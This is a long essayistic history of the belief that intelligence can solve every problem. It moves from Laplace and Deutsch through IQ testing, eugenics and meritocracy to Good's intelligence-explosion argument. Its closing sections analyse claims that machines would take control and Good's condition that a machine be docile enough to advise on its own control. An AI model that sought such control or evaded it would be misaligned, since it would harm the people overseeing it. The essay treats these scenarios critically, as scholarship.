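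Laplace wrote that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. Suppose that one of three urns contains only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows only this should put the chance of drawing a black ball from the third urn at one in three. If they learn that the first urn is white, the chance rises to one in two. If they learn that the second is white too, it becomes a certainty. The probability changes because the person has learned more, not because the urns have changed or the person has become cleverer.

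The intelligence Laplace imagined differs from a very clever mind because he gave it complete information as well as the ability to use it. Without that information, it would have to rely on probabilities, as people do. Later research on chaos showed that even tiny errors in the data can ruin a forecast.

He also warned about long arguments. If twenty witnesses pass a story along and each is 90 percent reliable, the chance that it arrives intact is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or less than one in eight. A distant conclusion in mathematics is as certain as the starting point, but each step in moral and political reasoning is only probable, so the risk of error grows with every step until it exceeds the chance of being right. Leibniz's system could have caught errors of calculation, but it could not have made uncertain premises more reliable.

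### Doubters within the Enlightenment

Laplace's caution was not unusual. Several of the most famous Enlightenment writers doubted that reason could do so much.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, people can use reason to work out whether what they want exists and how to get it, but reason can't make them want it. Someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on their finger without making any mistake in reasoning. If Hume is right, the first link in Condorcet's chain fails, because a person can know every truth and still not care about other people.

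Jean-Jacques Rousseau made his name in 1750 with a prize essay arguing that the arts and sciences had corrupted morals, so he denied that knowledge and virtue even tend to grow together. Voltaire attacked a different kind of optimism, Leibniz's argument that God, being perfect, must have created the best of all possible worlds. The New Atlantis' *The Optimistic Science of Leibniz* recounts how Voltaire's battered hero Candide wonders, if this is the best world, "what are the others like?" The joke doesn't directly count against the claim that reason can solve every problem, since someone who thinks the world is terrible may also think people can improve it. Voltaire himself campaigned against torture and wrongful executions, and he objected to people who explained suffering away.

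Immanuel Kant opened his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) by saying that human reason inevitably leads people to ask some questions that it can't answer. Three years later, in an essay on what enlightenment is, he wrote that people remain dependent on others' guidance because they lack the courage to use their own understanding, not because they lack understanding. In another essay that year, he wrote that nothing entirely straight can be made from the crooked wood that people are made of, a line that Isaiah Berlin often quoted.

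### Testing the three propositions

The idea that every real question has one true answer works well for questions of fact, such as whether a vaccine prevents a disease. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that social problems are different. A chess problem or a chemical analysis has a clear goal, and everyone can tell when it has been reached. Rittel and Webber called such problems "tame" and problems like street crime "wicked", because the way a person describes a wicked problem already implies a solution. Someone who thinks crime comes from too few police will want more police, and someone who thinks it comes from unemployment will want more jobs. Nobody can say when a wicked problem is solved, and every attempt to solve one has lasting effects, since a city can't build a motorway through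 a neighbourhood as a trial and then undo the effects.

This is a serious objection to the word "solve", but better knowledge can make a wicked problem much smaller even if it never produces an answer everyone accepts. Experts have never agreed on exactly what poverty is or what causes it, yet the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen by more than half since 1990.

Berlin's second proposition is that people can find the answers. Mathematicians discovered a limit to this in the field that Leibniz took as his model. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in formal logic, whether a proof of it exists. Their result rules out Leibniz's universal judge, but it makes little difference to most practical questions.

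The economist Friedrich Hayek identified a more practical obstacle in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If someone had all the relevant facts about an economy, he wrote, working out the best use of its resources would be a matter of pure logic. But no one ever has all those facts, because they are scattered among millions of people, such as the shipper who knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world start using less of it without anyone having to gather all the facts, although hardly any of them know why the price rose.

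Computers weaken Hayek's argument but don't defeat it entirely. They can gather far more information than any planner of the 1940s could, and a company can now track every ship and its cargo in real time. But people keep some facts to themselves because the facts are worth money, and they often don't know what they would give up for something until they have to choose. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute discusses Hayek alongside Herbert Simon, a political scientist and pioneer of AI, who argued that people build markets and bureaucracies because individual minds are so limited. The essay criticises forecasters who expect AI to bring about Condorcet's age of reason by dissolving these institutions. It treats AI as another system of the same general kind, one that will ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

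Berlin thought the third proposition, that all true answers fit together, was false. People value both freedom and equality, but if parents are free to spend what they like on their children's education, the children of the rich will start ahead. A government that prevents this takes something valuable from the parents. No discovery will show that either side was wrong to value what it did. Berlin recommended compromise and did not conclude that every choice is arbitrary. But he thought that some loss was unavoidable, and that people who denied this had often been willing to kill for a perfect society.

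Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce, would disagree. If freedom and equality matter only because they make people happy, then in principle someone could calculate the best mixture, and a very intelligent adviser could help a great deal. But many people don't accept that happiness is all that matters, and the adviser could not settle that disagreement by calculating more accurately.

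### Ignorance and conflict

Much of the argument about whether reason can solve every problem becomes clearer if we separate problems of ignorance from problems of conflicting interests. In a problem of ignorance, everyone involved wants the same result but nobody knows how to get it. For decades, stomach ulcers were such a problem. Doctors blamed stress and acid, and many patients suffered for years. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium caused most ulcers. Some colleagues resisted the idea, but nobody wanted patients to stay ill, and doctors now cure most of these cases with a short course of antibiotics.

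The dispute over Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile is mainly a conflict of interests. Egypt gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nile. In a long drought, Ethiopia will want to keep enough water behind the dam to generate electricity, and Egypt will want that water for its farms. Engineers on both sides understand the river well. The two governments negotiated for more than a decade, and Ethiopia opened the dam in 2025 without an agreement. Better rainfall forecasts would help both countries plan, but the governments would still have to settle which country should go short.

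Condorcet had studied both kinds of problem mathematically. In a 1785 book on voting, he considered a group deciding a question that has a right answer. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, and a larger group will do even better. This is a mathematical reason to expect progress from pooling knowledge.

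The same book shows that majority voting can fail to produce a winner when people want different things. For example, three citizens might disagree about how to spend a town's money. The first ranks the school first, then the hospital, then the road. The second ranks the hospital first, then the road, then the school. The third ranks the road first, then the school, then the hospital. Two of the three prefer the school to the hospital, two prefer the hospital to the road, and two prefer the road to the school. Whatever the town builds, a majority would have preferred something else. None of the three has made a mistake, so making them more intelligent would not produce a winner.

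Most real problems are only partly solvable by reasoning. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war is so destructive that there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each misjudges the other's strength, which better information could help correct. They may also see the settlement but not trust each other to keep to it once the balance of power shifts. An intelligent mediator might design inspections or guarantees that make cheating harder, but both sides have to accept them, and whoever expects to be stronger next year may prefer to wait.

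### Deutsch's principle of optimism

The physicist David Deutsch has given the strongest modern version of the claim that reason can solve every problem. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he states a principle of optimism, that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". He argues that any physical change people might want to make is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge, because an obstacle that no amount of knowledge could overcome would itself be a law of nature.

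Deutsch thinks that problems are inevitable and that each solution will bring new ones. He thinks people can solve those too, though they may not do it in time. An essay on the website Human Progress quotes his example of a winter night in Oxfordshire, which would kill an unprotected person within hours. The clothes, houses and power grid that keep people alive there all depend on knowledge. Malthus's mistake fits this view, since he tried to predict the future without allowing for what people would learn.

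Deutsch also has an answer to the problem of conflict, which is that new knowledge can create options neither side had before. If Egypt could make fresh water from the sea at almost no cost, the Ethiopian dam would matter much less. This is a strength of his view that opponents overlook when they treat every conflict as permanent. His answer works less well when two people want something because only one person can have it, such as the presidency. Deutsch believes that moral knowledge can grow as scientific knowledge does, so he can say that a ruler who clings to office is making a moral mistake. Hume would say that the ruler may not be ignorant of anything. If "insufficient knowledge" includes wanting the wrong things, it is hard to imagine any evil that would count against Deutsch's principle.

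The Human Progress essay uses Deutsch to defend AI. It says that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would probably also be "a panacea for discovering and preventing" almost every other threat to human existence. Discovering a threat mostly takes knowledge, but preventing it also takes equipment, money and people who agree to act. Deutsch can reply that people could get all of these if they knew how, but his principle would then be a claim about what is possible, while the essay predicts what an AI would probably do.

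Some people cite Deutsch in support of superintelligence, but he also thinks that no mind could be beyond human understanding. An old computer can run any program a new one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, so with enough time and memory a person could understand any explanation an AI could. A machine might think a thousand times faster and forget nothing, which would be an enormous practical advantage, but in his view it would still have to guess at explanations, test them and correct its mistakes, as human scientists do.

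## How intelligence became a single scale and a claim to rule

Deutsch's view that any human mind could understand anything would have seemed fairly ordinary to many earlier philosophers. In *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, the philosopher explains that Hobbes, Locke and Kant wrote about reason as a faculty that everyone has but some use more than others. Intelligence is a newer idea, and from the start people have thought of it as something a person can have more or less of. The belief that minds rank on one scale depends on that change.

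Cave's two histories of the idea differ on how continuous it has been. *Intelligence*, his 2017 essay for the magazine Aeon, traces the idea continuously from Plato to the British prime minister of the day. In his 2020 paper, Cave concedes that for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, few people thought mental ability gave anyone a right to rule. The paper is more accurate, and it makes the modern belief look more recent and less inevitable.

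### Plato's navigator and Aristotle's slaves

In the *Republic*, Plato argued that philosophers should rule because only they understand what is good for a city. He compared the city to a ship on which the sailors fight over the helm and call the one person who understands navigation a useless stargazer. He evidently thought that the people who knew most had hardly any power. He tried to change this by sailing to Sicily twice to teach philosophy to Dionysius the Younger, the ruler of Syracuse, but Dionysius ignored the lessons and kept his power.

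Plato, too, asked for more than intelligence in a ruler. Cave quotes his requirement that a ruler should have a good memory, learn quickly and be a friend of truth, but leaves out justice, courage and temperance, which Plato lists in the same sentence. Plato also wanted his rulers to own no property and to train until they were fifty, and he thought women could be among them.

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, used differences in reason to defend Greek society as it was. He argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, and that they are better off with a master. He thought women could deliberate, but without authority. Yet Greeks mostly acquired slaves through war and trade, regardless of their ability to deliberate, and Aristotle admitted that some of his contemporaries thought slavery rested only on force.

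Elsewhere in the same book, Aristotle gave a reason to doubt that the ablest few should rule. He wrote that many ordinary people judging together may do better than a few excellent ones, much as a dinner that many people contribute to can be better than one that a single person pays for. Condorcet's calculation about majorities supports a similar conclusion. Cave does not mention Aristotle's argument, which does not fit well with his picture of Aristotle as the founder of a tradition of rule by the clever.

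### Talent against birth

Medieval kings claimed their thrones by birth or by the will of God, and Christian writers ranked piety well above cleverness. China chose officials by written examination for about thirteen centuries, but the exams tested mastery of the Confucian classics, and the emperor had usually inherited his throne.

European and American republicans needed something to replace birth as a claim to rule. In 1813 Thomas Jefferson wrote to John Adams, his predecessor as US president, that there is a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Adams had already told him that aristocracy rests on beauty, wealth, birth, genius and virtue, and that any one of the first three could overpower the last two. He later defined an aristocrat as anyone who could influence one vote besides his own. If power is the ability to influence other people, good looks and an inheritance may well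 give someone more of it than genius would.

Jefferson wrote of talents in the plural. *The Culture of Intelligence* (Carson, 2003) describes how people came to speak instead of a single intelligence that individuals possess in different degrees, and how it gained much greater importance, above all in the United States. *The Measure of Merit* (Carson, 2006), the book on which Cave draws most for this period, examines how France and the United States, two republics that had declared their citizens equal, dealt with the fear that people differ in ability by nature. In a review of the book, Chelle (2009) explains that talent appealed to such republics because citizens could accept unequal rewards more easily if the abilities that earned them came from nature and not from a king.

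Colonial governments applied the same reasoning to whole peoples. According to Cave, Europeans claimed that other peoples were less intelligent, concluded that these peoples could not govern themselves, and treated conquest as a right or even a duty. Frederic Farrar, a Victorian clergyman whom Cave quotes via the historian Michael Adas, excused the extermination of the Tasmanians by claiming that such peoples had added nothing to the world's knowledge.

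Jefferson had already argued against this in an 1809 letter to Henri Grégoire, a French priest who had collected writings by Black authors. He wrote that the talent of Black people, whatever its degree, was no measure of their rights. He added that Isaac Newton understood more than others, but that this did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson nevertheless enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. His example suggests that slavery depended more on the money it made for slaveholders than on a theory of intellect, and that Cave may overstate the theory's role.

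Some liberals wanted mental rank to count within a democracy as well. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the better educated, and British graduates could vote for separate university members of parliament until Parliament abolished those seats in 1948. Mill's argument is stronger than the colonial one because he wanted every self-supporting person who could read, write and do simple sums to have at least one vote. The philosopher David Estlund has answered that someone may know better than others and still have no right to be their boss. For example, a doctor knows more about diet than a patient but cannot order the patient to eat vegetables.

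### Measuring skulls, families and reflexes

The first people who tried to put a number on mental rank measured skulls. In the 1830s Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia doctor, filled skulls from around the world with seed, and later with lead shot, and compared how much they held. On average, white people's skulls held the most. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann made similar measurements at about the same time, but he concluded that the overlap between races mattered more than the averages and used his results to argue against slavery.

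Cave relies heavily here on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that Morton had unconsciously skewed his figures. Anthropologists who remeasured about half of the skulls in 2011 found Morton's measurements mostly accurate, although other scholars have since defended parts of Gould's criticism. Morton's greater mistake was to assume that a larger skull meant a better mind, when larger people tend to have larger heads. Cave is also too early in writing that skull measurement had collapsed by the middle of the nineteenth century, since the French surgeon Paul Broca kept measuring heads and brains until his death in 1880.

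The English scientist Francis Galton concluded that ability is inherited after counting the eminent relatives of eminent men. For *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he studied about 1,000 eminent men from 300 families, according to the historian David Brydan's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science* (Sabers en acció, 2025). Galton considered about one man in 4,000 eminent, yet for every hundred leading men in his sample he found 31 eminent fathers, 41 eminent brothers and 48 eminent sons, with far fewer among more distant relatives.

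Galton realised that an eminent father can also provide schooling, money and useful friends. He replied that popes had often brought up their nephews with every advantage, yet these young men had become eminent less often than the sons of gifted men. He admitted that he had not studied the Italian families with any particular care. Galton also used counts of famous men to grade whole races. He placed the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above the British, and the British about two grades above Africans. But he thought eminence required zeal and a capacity for hard work as well as intellect.

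In 1884 Galton opened a laboratory in London where visitors paid threepence to have their eyesight, grip strength and reaction speed measured. The American psychologist James Cattell gave similar tests to students at Columbia University. In 1901 Clark Wissler, one of Cattell's students, found that the results barely correlated with one another or with the students' marks, so the tests gave no reason to think that the mind had a single scale.

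### How one number comes out of many tests

The French psychologist Alfred Binet succeeded with a more modest aim. France had made schooling compulsory, and the government wanted to find children who needed special classes. In 1905 Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published thirty tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and one of the hardest was to explain how weariness differs from sadness. In their 1908 version, they arranged the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, which gave each child a mental level.

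Binet did not think he had measured intelligence the way one measures length, because mental qualities cannot be laid end to end. He protested against treating a child's level as fixed and designed exercises to raise it.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman had proposed a bolder idea in 1904. He noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he thought a single general intelligence explained this. Psychologists now call it the general intelligence factor, or g. The table gives some of his figures for boys at an English preparatory school. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they had no connection. The last column shows an estimate, calculated with a later version of his method, of how closely each subject follows the general factor.

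| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Link to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.77 |

If two subjects share only the general factor, their correlation should equal the product of their links to it. For classics and French, the product is 0.95 × 0.86, or 0.82, and the actual correlation is 0.83. The other five products are also within about 0.03 of the actual correlations, so one factor accounts for the whole table well. Squaring a subject's link gives the share of the differences in its marks that the factor accounts for, which is about 90 percent for classics and 59 percent for mathematics.

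This pattern has held up much better than most findings in psychology. But in 1916 another English psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that it does not require a single general power. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unconnected abilities, and that classics uses a random 81 of them and mathematics a random 64. The two subjects will share about 52 abilities, and the correlation between them will be 52 divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or 0.72. Spearman would expect the same correlation from a single factor linked to classics at 0.9 and to mathematics at 0.8, because 0.9 × 0.8 is also 0.72. We therefore can't determine from the table which explanation is right.

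Either way, the factor summarises how people differ from one another. Other kinds of mind may not differ in the same way. A pocket calculator can beat anyone at long division but cannot read a sentence. Placing people, octopuses and computers on one scale would require evidence that their abilities also rise and fall together, which tests on schoolboys cannot provide.

### IQ, the army and eugenics

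Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, turned Binet's test into a way to rank everyone. In his 1916 version, a child's intelligence quotient, or IQ, was mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This formula makes little sense for adults, because a typical person of fifty does not solve puzzles twice as well as one of twenty-five. Modern testers therefore compare people with others their own age, set the average at 100 and adjust the scores so about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115.

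An IQ is therefore closer to a rank than to an amount. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. By the usual formula, only about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people now alive. People who talk about machines with an IQ in the thousands are using the scale far beyond the range where it has meaning.

When the United States entered the First World War, Terman and other psychologists persuaded the army to test about 1.75 million men and grade them from A to E. The grades helped decide who trained as an officer. Recruits who could read English had to know, for example, that Crisco was a food product and that Christy Mathewson played baseball. Even so, the tests made the psychologists famous, and by 1925 Terman's own tests were selling 1.5 million copies a year, according to Brydan.

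Carl Brigham of Princeton used the army's data in 1923 to rank northern Europeans above other Europeans, and Black Americans last. His own figures suggested he was wrong, because immigrants who had lived in the United States for over twenty years scored about as well as white recruits born there, while newcomers scored much lower. Brigham decided that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before, although the newcomers were obviously less used to English and to American life. He withdrew the analysis in 1930.

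Cave says that Brigham's work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. Psychologists who searched the records of Congress in the 1980s found that politicians hardly mentioned the tests when debating the 1924 immigration act, although one of those psychologists, Richard Herrnstein, had a stake in defending testing. Cave also says that Brigham designed the SAT, the American college entrance test, to keep the leading universities predominantly white. That is doubtful as an account of how the universities behaved, because a test could threaten their old elite as well as protect it. In the 1920s Harvard, Yale and Princeton limited the number of Jewish students mainly by judging applicants' "character", because Jewish applicants did well in examinations. Harvard then adopted the SAT in the 1930s to find scholarship students outside the usual expensive schools.

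The tie to eugenics is beyond dispute. Galton invented the word in 1883 for the project of breeding better human beings, and Terman and Brigham both belonged to the movement. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman to whom a version of Binet's test had given a mental age of nine. A witness had judged her baby daughter abnormal too, but the girl later made her school's honour roll. Cave's Aeon essay says that 20,000 women in California alone suffered the same fate after poor test scores. That number is roughly the total for men and women together, and it includes many patients whom doctors had diagnosed as mentally ill. (Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, argue that eugenic thinking lives on in it.)

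The eugenicists' main prediction also proved wrong. Terman feared that people with low scores would have the most children and drag the average down. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that average scores had risen across much of the world, typically by about three points a decade, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

Herrnstein and Charles Murray still argued in *The Bell Curve* (1994) that genes played a part in the unequal scores of different racial groups. The biologist Richard Lewontin had already explained why evidence about inheritance within a group can't show this. If a farmer sows one handful of mixed seed in rich soil and another in poor soil, genes may explain all the differences in height within each plot, even though the soil causes the whole difference in average height between them.

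The single number never became as important in France, Binet's country, as it did in the United States. Carson found that the French continued to reward success in demanding examinations and left the assessment of intelligence more to experts. France also inherited the ideas of Plato and Aristotle, so those ideas cannot explain why Americans became so fond of IQ.

### A satire of rule by the clever

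In *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, the British sociologist Michael Young (1958) imagined a Britain that had matched power to intelligence. The narrator is a complacent historian writing in 2034. Merit there means intelligence plus effort, and the country has "rule not so much by the people as by the cleverest people". Each member of the elite has an IQ above 125, and the top posts go to those above 160. The narrator cannot understand why crowds have wrecked the Ministry of Education. He is sure their movement will fail, but a closing note reports that he died in the next riot.

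Many readers missed the joke, and politicians took up the word "meritocracy" as praise. In a newspaper article, *Down with meritocracy*, Young (2001) complained that the prime minister, Tony Blair, was one of them. Young agreed that employers should choose people for jobs on merit, but he objected to a class of people who pass one kind of test, hand their advantages to their children and believe they deserve whatever they can get. In an aristocracy, the poor could at least tell themselves they had been unlucky.

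He also thought that selection at school had deprived working people of their leaders. Ernest Bevin left school at 11, drove a cart and organised dockers before he became foreign secretary in 1945. Young suggests that in a perfect meritocracy, someone like Bevin would go to university and never join a union. Bevin's career also supports Adams's view of power, because he owed his position to the many thousands of workers he had organised.

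Young and Cave make opposite complaints about the 11-Plus, the examination that once decided which secondary school English children attended. Cave, who took it, objects that it favoured the white middle classes, so it often failed to pick the most able children. Young worried more about what would happen if selection worked. A fairer test would answer Cave's complaint but strengthen Young's, because the people who failed it would have no excuse.

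### Who still believes it

Politicians and businesspeople still talk this way. In Moore's interview *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan* (2026), Brydan cites Elon Musk's call for "high-IQ revolutionaries" to reform the government and Donald Trump's description of Somalis as "low-IQ people". He traces the fashion partly to Silicon Valley in the 1990s, where admirers of company founders treated great wealth as a sign of great intellect.

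Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues found a milder version among academics in a 2015 study in *Science*. They asked 1,820 professors, researchers and graduate students in 30 fields how strongly they agreed that, for example, a top scholar in their field needs a special aptitude "that just can't be taught". People in mathematics, physics and philosophy tended to agree, while people in education and psychology tended not to. In fields that valued innate talent more, women made up a smaller share of new PhDs, with a correlation of about −0.6. Black Americans were also scarcer in these fields, but Asian Americans were not. The researchers suggested that people associate brilliance with white and Asian men, so others get less encouragement to enter these fields.

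The economists Ginther and Kahn disputed this explanation later that year in *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*. When they added each field's scores on the GRE, the entrance test for American graduate schools, beliefs about talent no longer predicted a field's gender distribution, but the amount of mathematics in the field did. Donna Ginther argues in KU's *Math key factor in career fields where women are underrepresented* (2015) that girls who take less mathematics early in secondary school end up on a different path through college.

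Cimpian and Leslie (2015) answered in their *Response to comment* that the economists had put several nearly identical measures into one calculation, exceeding the recommended limit for such overlap more than a hundred times, which made it impossible to separate the influence of one measure from another. When Cimpian and Leslie avoided this problem, beliefs about talent again predicted the gaps. This evidence can't settle the matter, because there are only 30 fields to compare and mathematics and the cult of brilliance are so often found together. Philosophy fits Cimpian and Leslie's account better than their critics', since it uses little mathematics and still has few women.

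Later studies mostly support the original pattern, though they come largely from the same group. In *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015) found the same pattern in the opinions of the general public. Another team that included Cimpian and Leslie searched 14 million student reviews of teachers in 18 fields and found that students used "brilliant" and "genius" more often in fields with fewer women and Black Americans. These studies don't test whether the fields really require brilliance, and the surveys don't show that academics think it brings power outside the university.

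Noah Smith conjectures that clever people overrate the quality that made them stand out. He offers this to explain why many people in the technology industry find it almost unthinkable that intelligence might be just one ingredient of production among others, but he cites no survey. The idea is plausible, because psychologists have found that people tend to define success by the traits they have themselves. But to confirm it, a researcher would need to show that clever people value intelligence more than others do, and more than it deserves. There are also exceptions, since Smith, Young and Cave are all clever people who doubt the importance of intelligence.

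### What other cultures count as intelligence

People in other cultures often include good behaviour in what they call intelligence. In a study published in 2001, Elena Grigorenko, Robert Sternberg and colleagues found that Luo people in a village in western Kenya used four main terms for it. *Rieko* covers knowledge and skill, including what children learn at school. *Luoro* means respect and consideration for others, *winjo* means understanding how to deal with a situation, and *paro* means thinking for oneself and taking the initiative. Of the four, only a child's reputation for *rieko* was associated with good marks and scores on Western-style tests.

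In a related study that bears more directly on the single scale, the same researchers tested 85 Kenyan children on the herbal medicines that local people use against parasites and other illnesses. Children who knew more about the herbs tended to do slightly worse on tests of vocabulary and school subjects, most likely because families differed in whether they wanted their children to spend time on school or on practical skills. The sample was small and the herb test measured knowledge more than reasoning, but the results show how much a child's rank can depend on who chooses the questions.

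In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Serpell made a similar point by asking Zambian and English children to copy patterns. The English children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children, many of whom made wire toys, did better with wire. The two groups did equally well with clay.

These findings are compatible with Spearman's. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham collected 97 sets of test results from 31 non-Western countries, covering more than 52,000 people, and found a general factor in nearly all of them. In most places, people who do well on one reasoning test apparently tend to do well on others, whether or not the local word for intelligence also covers respect. The contrast between the West and elsewhere is also weaker than it may seem, since Americans whom Sternberg asked in 1981 counted social competence as part of intelligence too.

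This difference in meaning matters for the claim that intelligence is the answer to every problem. People who expect more intelligence to make the world better may take the word to include consideration for others, while citing test scores that measure only reasoning.

### What a bad history can prove

None of this history makes the single scale false. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed much of modern statistics, including correlation, which researchers who despise eugenics use every day. Cave writes that the misuse of intelligence does not discredit testing as a whole, and that he is not taking a stance on the science. Test scores predict how well people do at school and, less strongly, at work, whatever Terman believed about race.

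Some critics go further than Cave. Zipory argues in *Intelligence* that inequality is built into the modern concept, not just introduced by biased tests. He is right that a scale must rank some people above others, but a ranking does not by itself give those at the top a claim to rule, as the example of height shows. Goodey, in *A History of Intelligence and "Intellectual Disability"*, starts from the hypothesis that intelligence and its opposite are merely accidents of history. That is hard to reconcile with the results from 31 countries, although history does help explain why people came to care so much about this ability and not about patience or courage.

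If powerful people would have believed in a scale of intelligence with themselves at the top whether or not it existed, then their belief in it, however obvious it seemed to them, should not persuade anyone else. Brigham's own figures contained evidence against his ranking, and he explained it away.

Cave also uses the history to explain why people fear superintelligence. Near the end of *Intelligence*, he says that people who think the best positions should go to the brainiest will naturally expect bigger-brained robots to send them to the bottom of the heap. His 2020 paper adds that wealthy white men have warned the loudest about such machines, and that they must either give way to the machines or give up the idea that has justified their own position. This is a shrewd criticism of anyone who thinks intelligence confers a right to rule. But someone can agree with Jefferson that it confers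 no such right and still fear that a very capable machine would take power anyway.

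## How the belief passed to machines

The fear that thinking machines would take power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that such machines would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He said little about how they would get so far ahead. Irving Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, later offered an argument for how this could happen.

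### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Most of his paper is about how brains store meaning, and the famous argument takes up only a few sentences. It runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
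2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

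Good said little about how anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. The scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that nobody needed a machine with human intelligence, since having children was the usual and easier way to make human brains. Good answered, without giving evidence, that if a machine of ordinary intellect were possible, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost twice as much.

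The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Suppose there were a fair way to score how well a machine designs other machines, and the first machine scored 100 and its successor 110. What happens next depends on how each gain compares with the one before.

| Each new gain is | Score after 5 generations | After 10 | After 50 | Upper limit |
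|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent larger | 161 | 259 | 11,739 | None |
| The same size | 150 | 200 | 600 | None |
| 20 percent smaller | 134 | 145 | Just under 150 | 150 |
| Half as large | 119 | Just under 120 | Just under 120 | 120 |

If gains keep shrinking at these rates, working faster only brings the machines to their limit sooner. If the gains instead went 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the generation number), the score would eventually pass any figure, but it would take more than 12,000 generations to double.

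Good's definitions don't determine which pattern is right. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates the thesis as a question about the returns on using intelligence to make more intelligence, and calls it an open problem. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who thinks the whole scenario is silly, agrees in *Superintelligence* (2016) that the limit is unknown. He says that the cleverest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out.

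Good's first machine far surpasses everyone by definition, so people would still be behind it even if returns shrank and its successors hardly improved on it. Shrinking returns are a stronger objection when the first machine starts at about the human level and is supposed to improve from there.

### Where power enters the argument

Good's argument about intelligence becomes a claim about power through its second premise, where he treats a good design as if it were a working machine. An engineer with a brilliant chip design still needs a factory to make the chip and people to test it. Good partly saw this, since he wrote that a machine might improve itself by acquiring new equipment, but he did not say who would pay for the equipment or install it. A defender can reply that software could rewrite itself on the computers it already had, without needing a factory. The question would then be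 how much a program can improve without better hardware.

The docility condition also presupposes the power claim, because people would need a machine's advice on controlling it only if its intelligence made it hard to control. The condition is slightly circular too, because a machine that would give honest advice on how to control it is already under a good deal of control.

Good was less optimistic than his admirers. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought the machines would create social problems and "might" be able to solve both these and older ones. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably be "extinction",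 because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

His forecast that the machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century was wrong. But he expected it to use a huge artificial neural network, to learn from reward and punishment and to be very good with language, which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems. (He also expected its parts to talk to each other by tiny radio transmitters.)

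### Problem solvers at RAND

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that the idea of superintelligence owes a great deal to the RAND Corporation, the American think tank where strategists planned for nuclear war. In his view, the idea that intelligence is pure calculation, apart from culture or politics, developed there.

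In 1957 Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND, working there with Herbert Simon, produced a program called the General Problem Solver, a name that comes close to the claim that intelligence is the answer to every problem. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference between where they are and where they need to be is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so the father needs a garage to supply one.

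The program solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but only after a person had told it what counted as the goal, which moves were allowed and which differences each move reduced. These were "tame" problems in Rittel and Webber's sense. With a problem like street crime, specifying these things is most of the difficulty. In 1957 Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion in a match.

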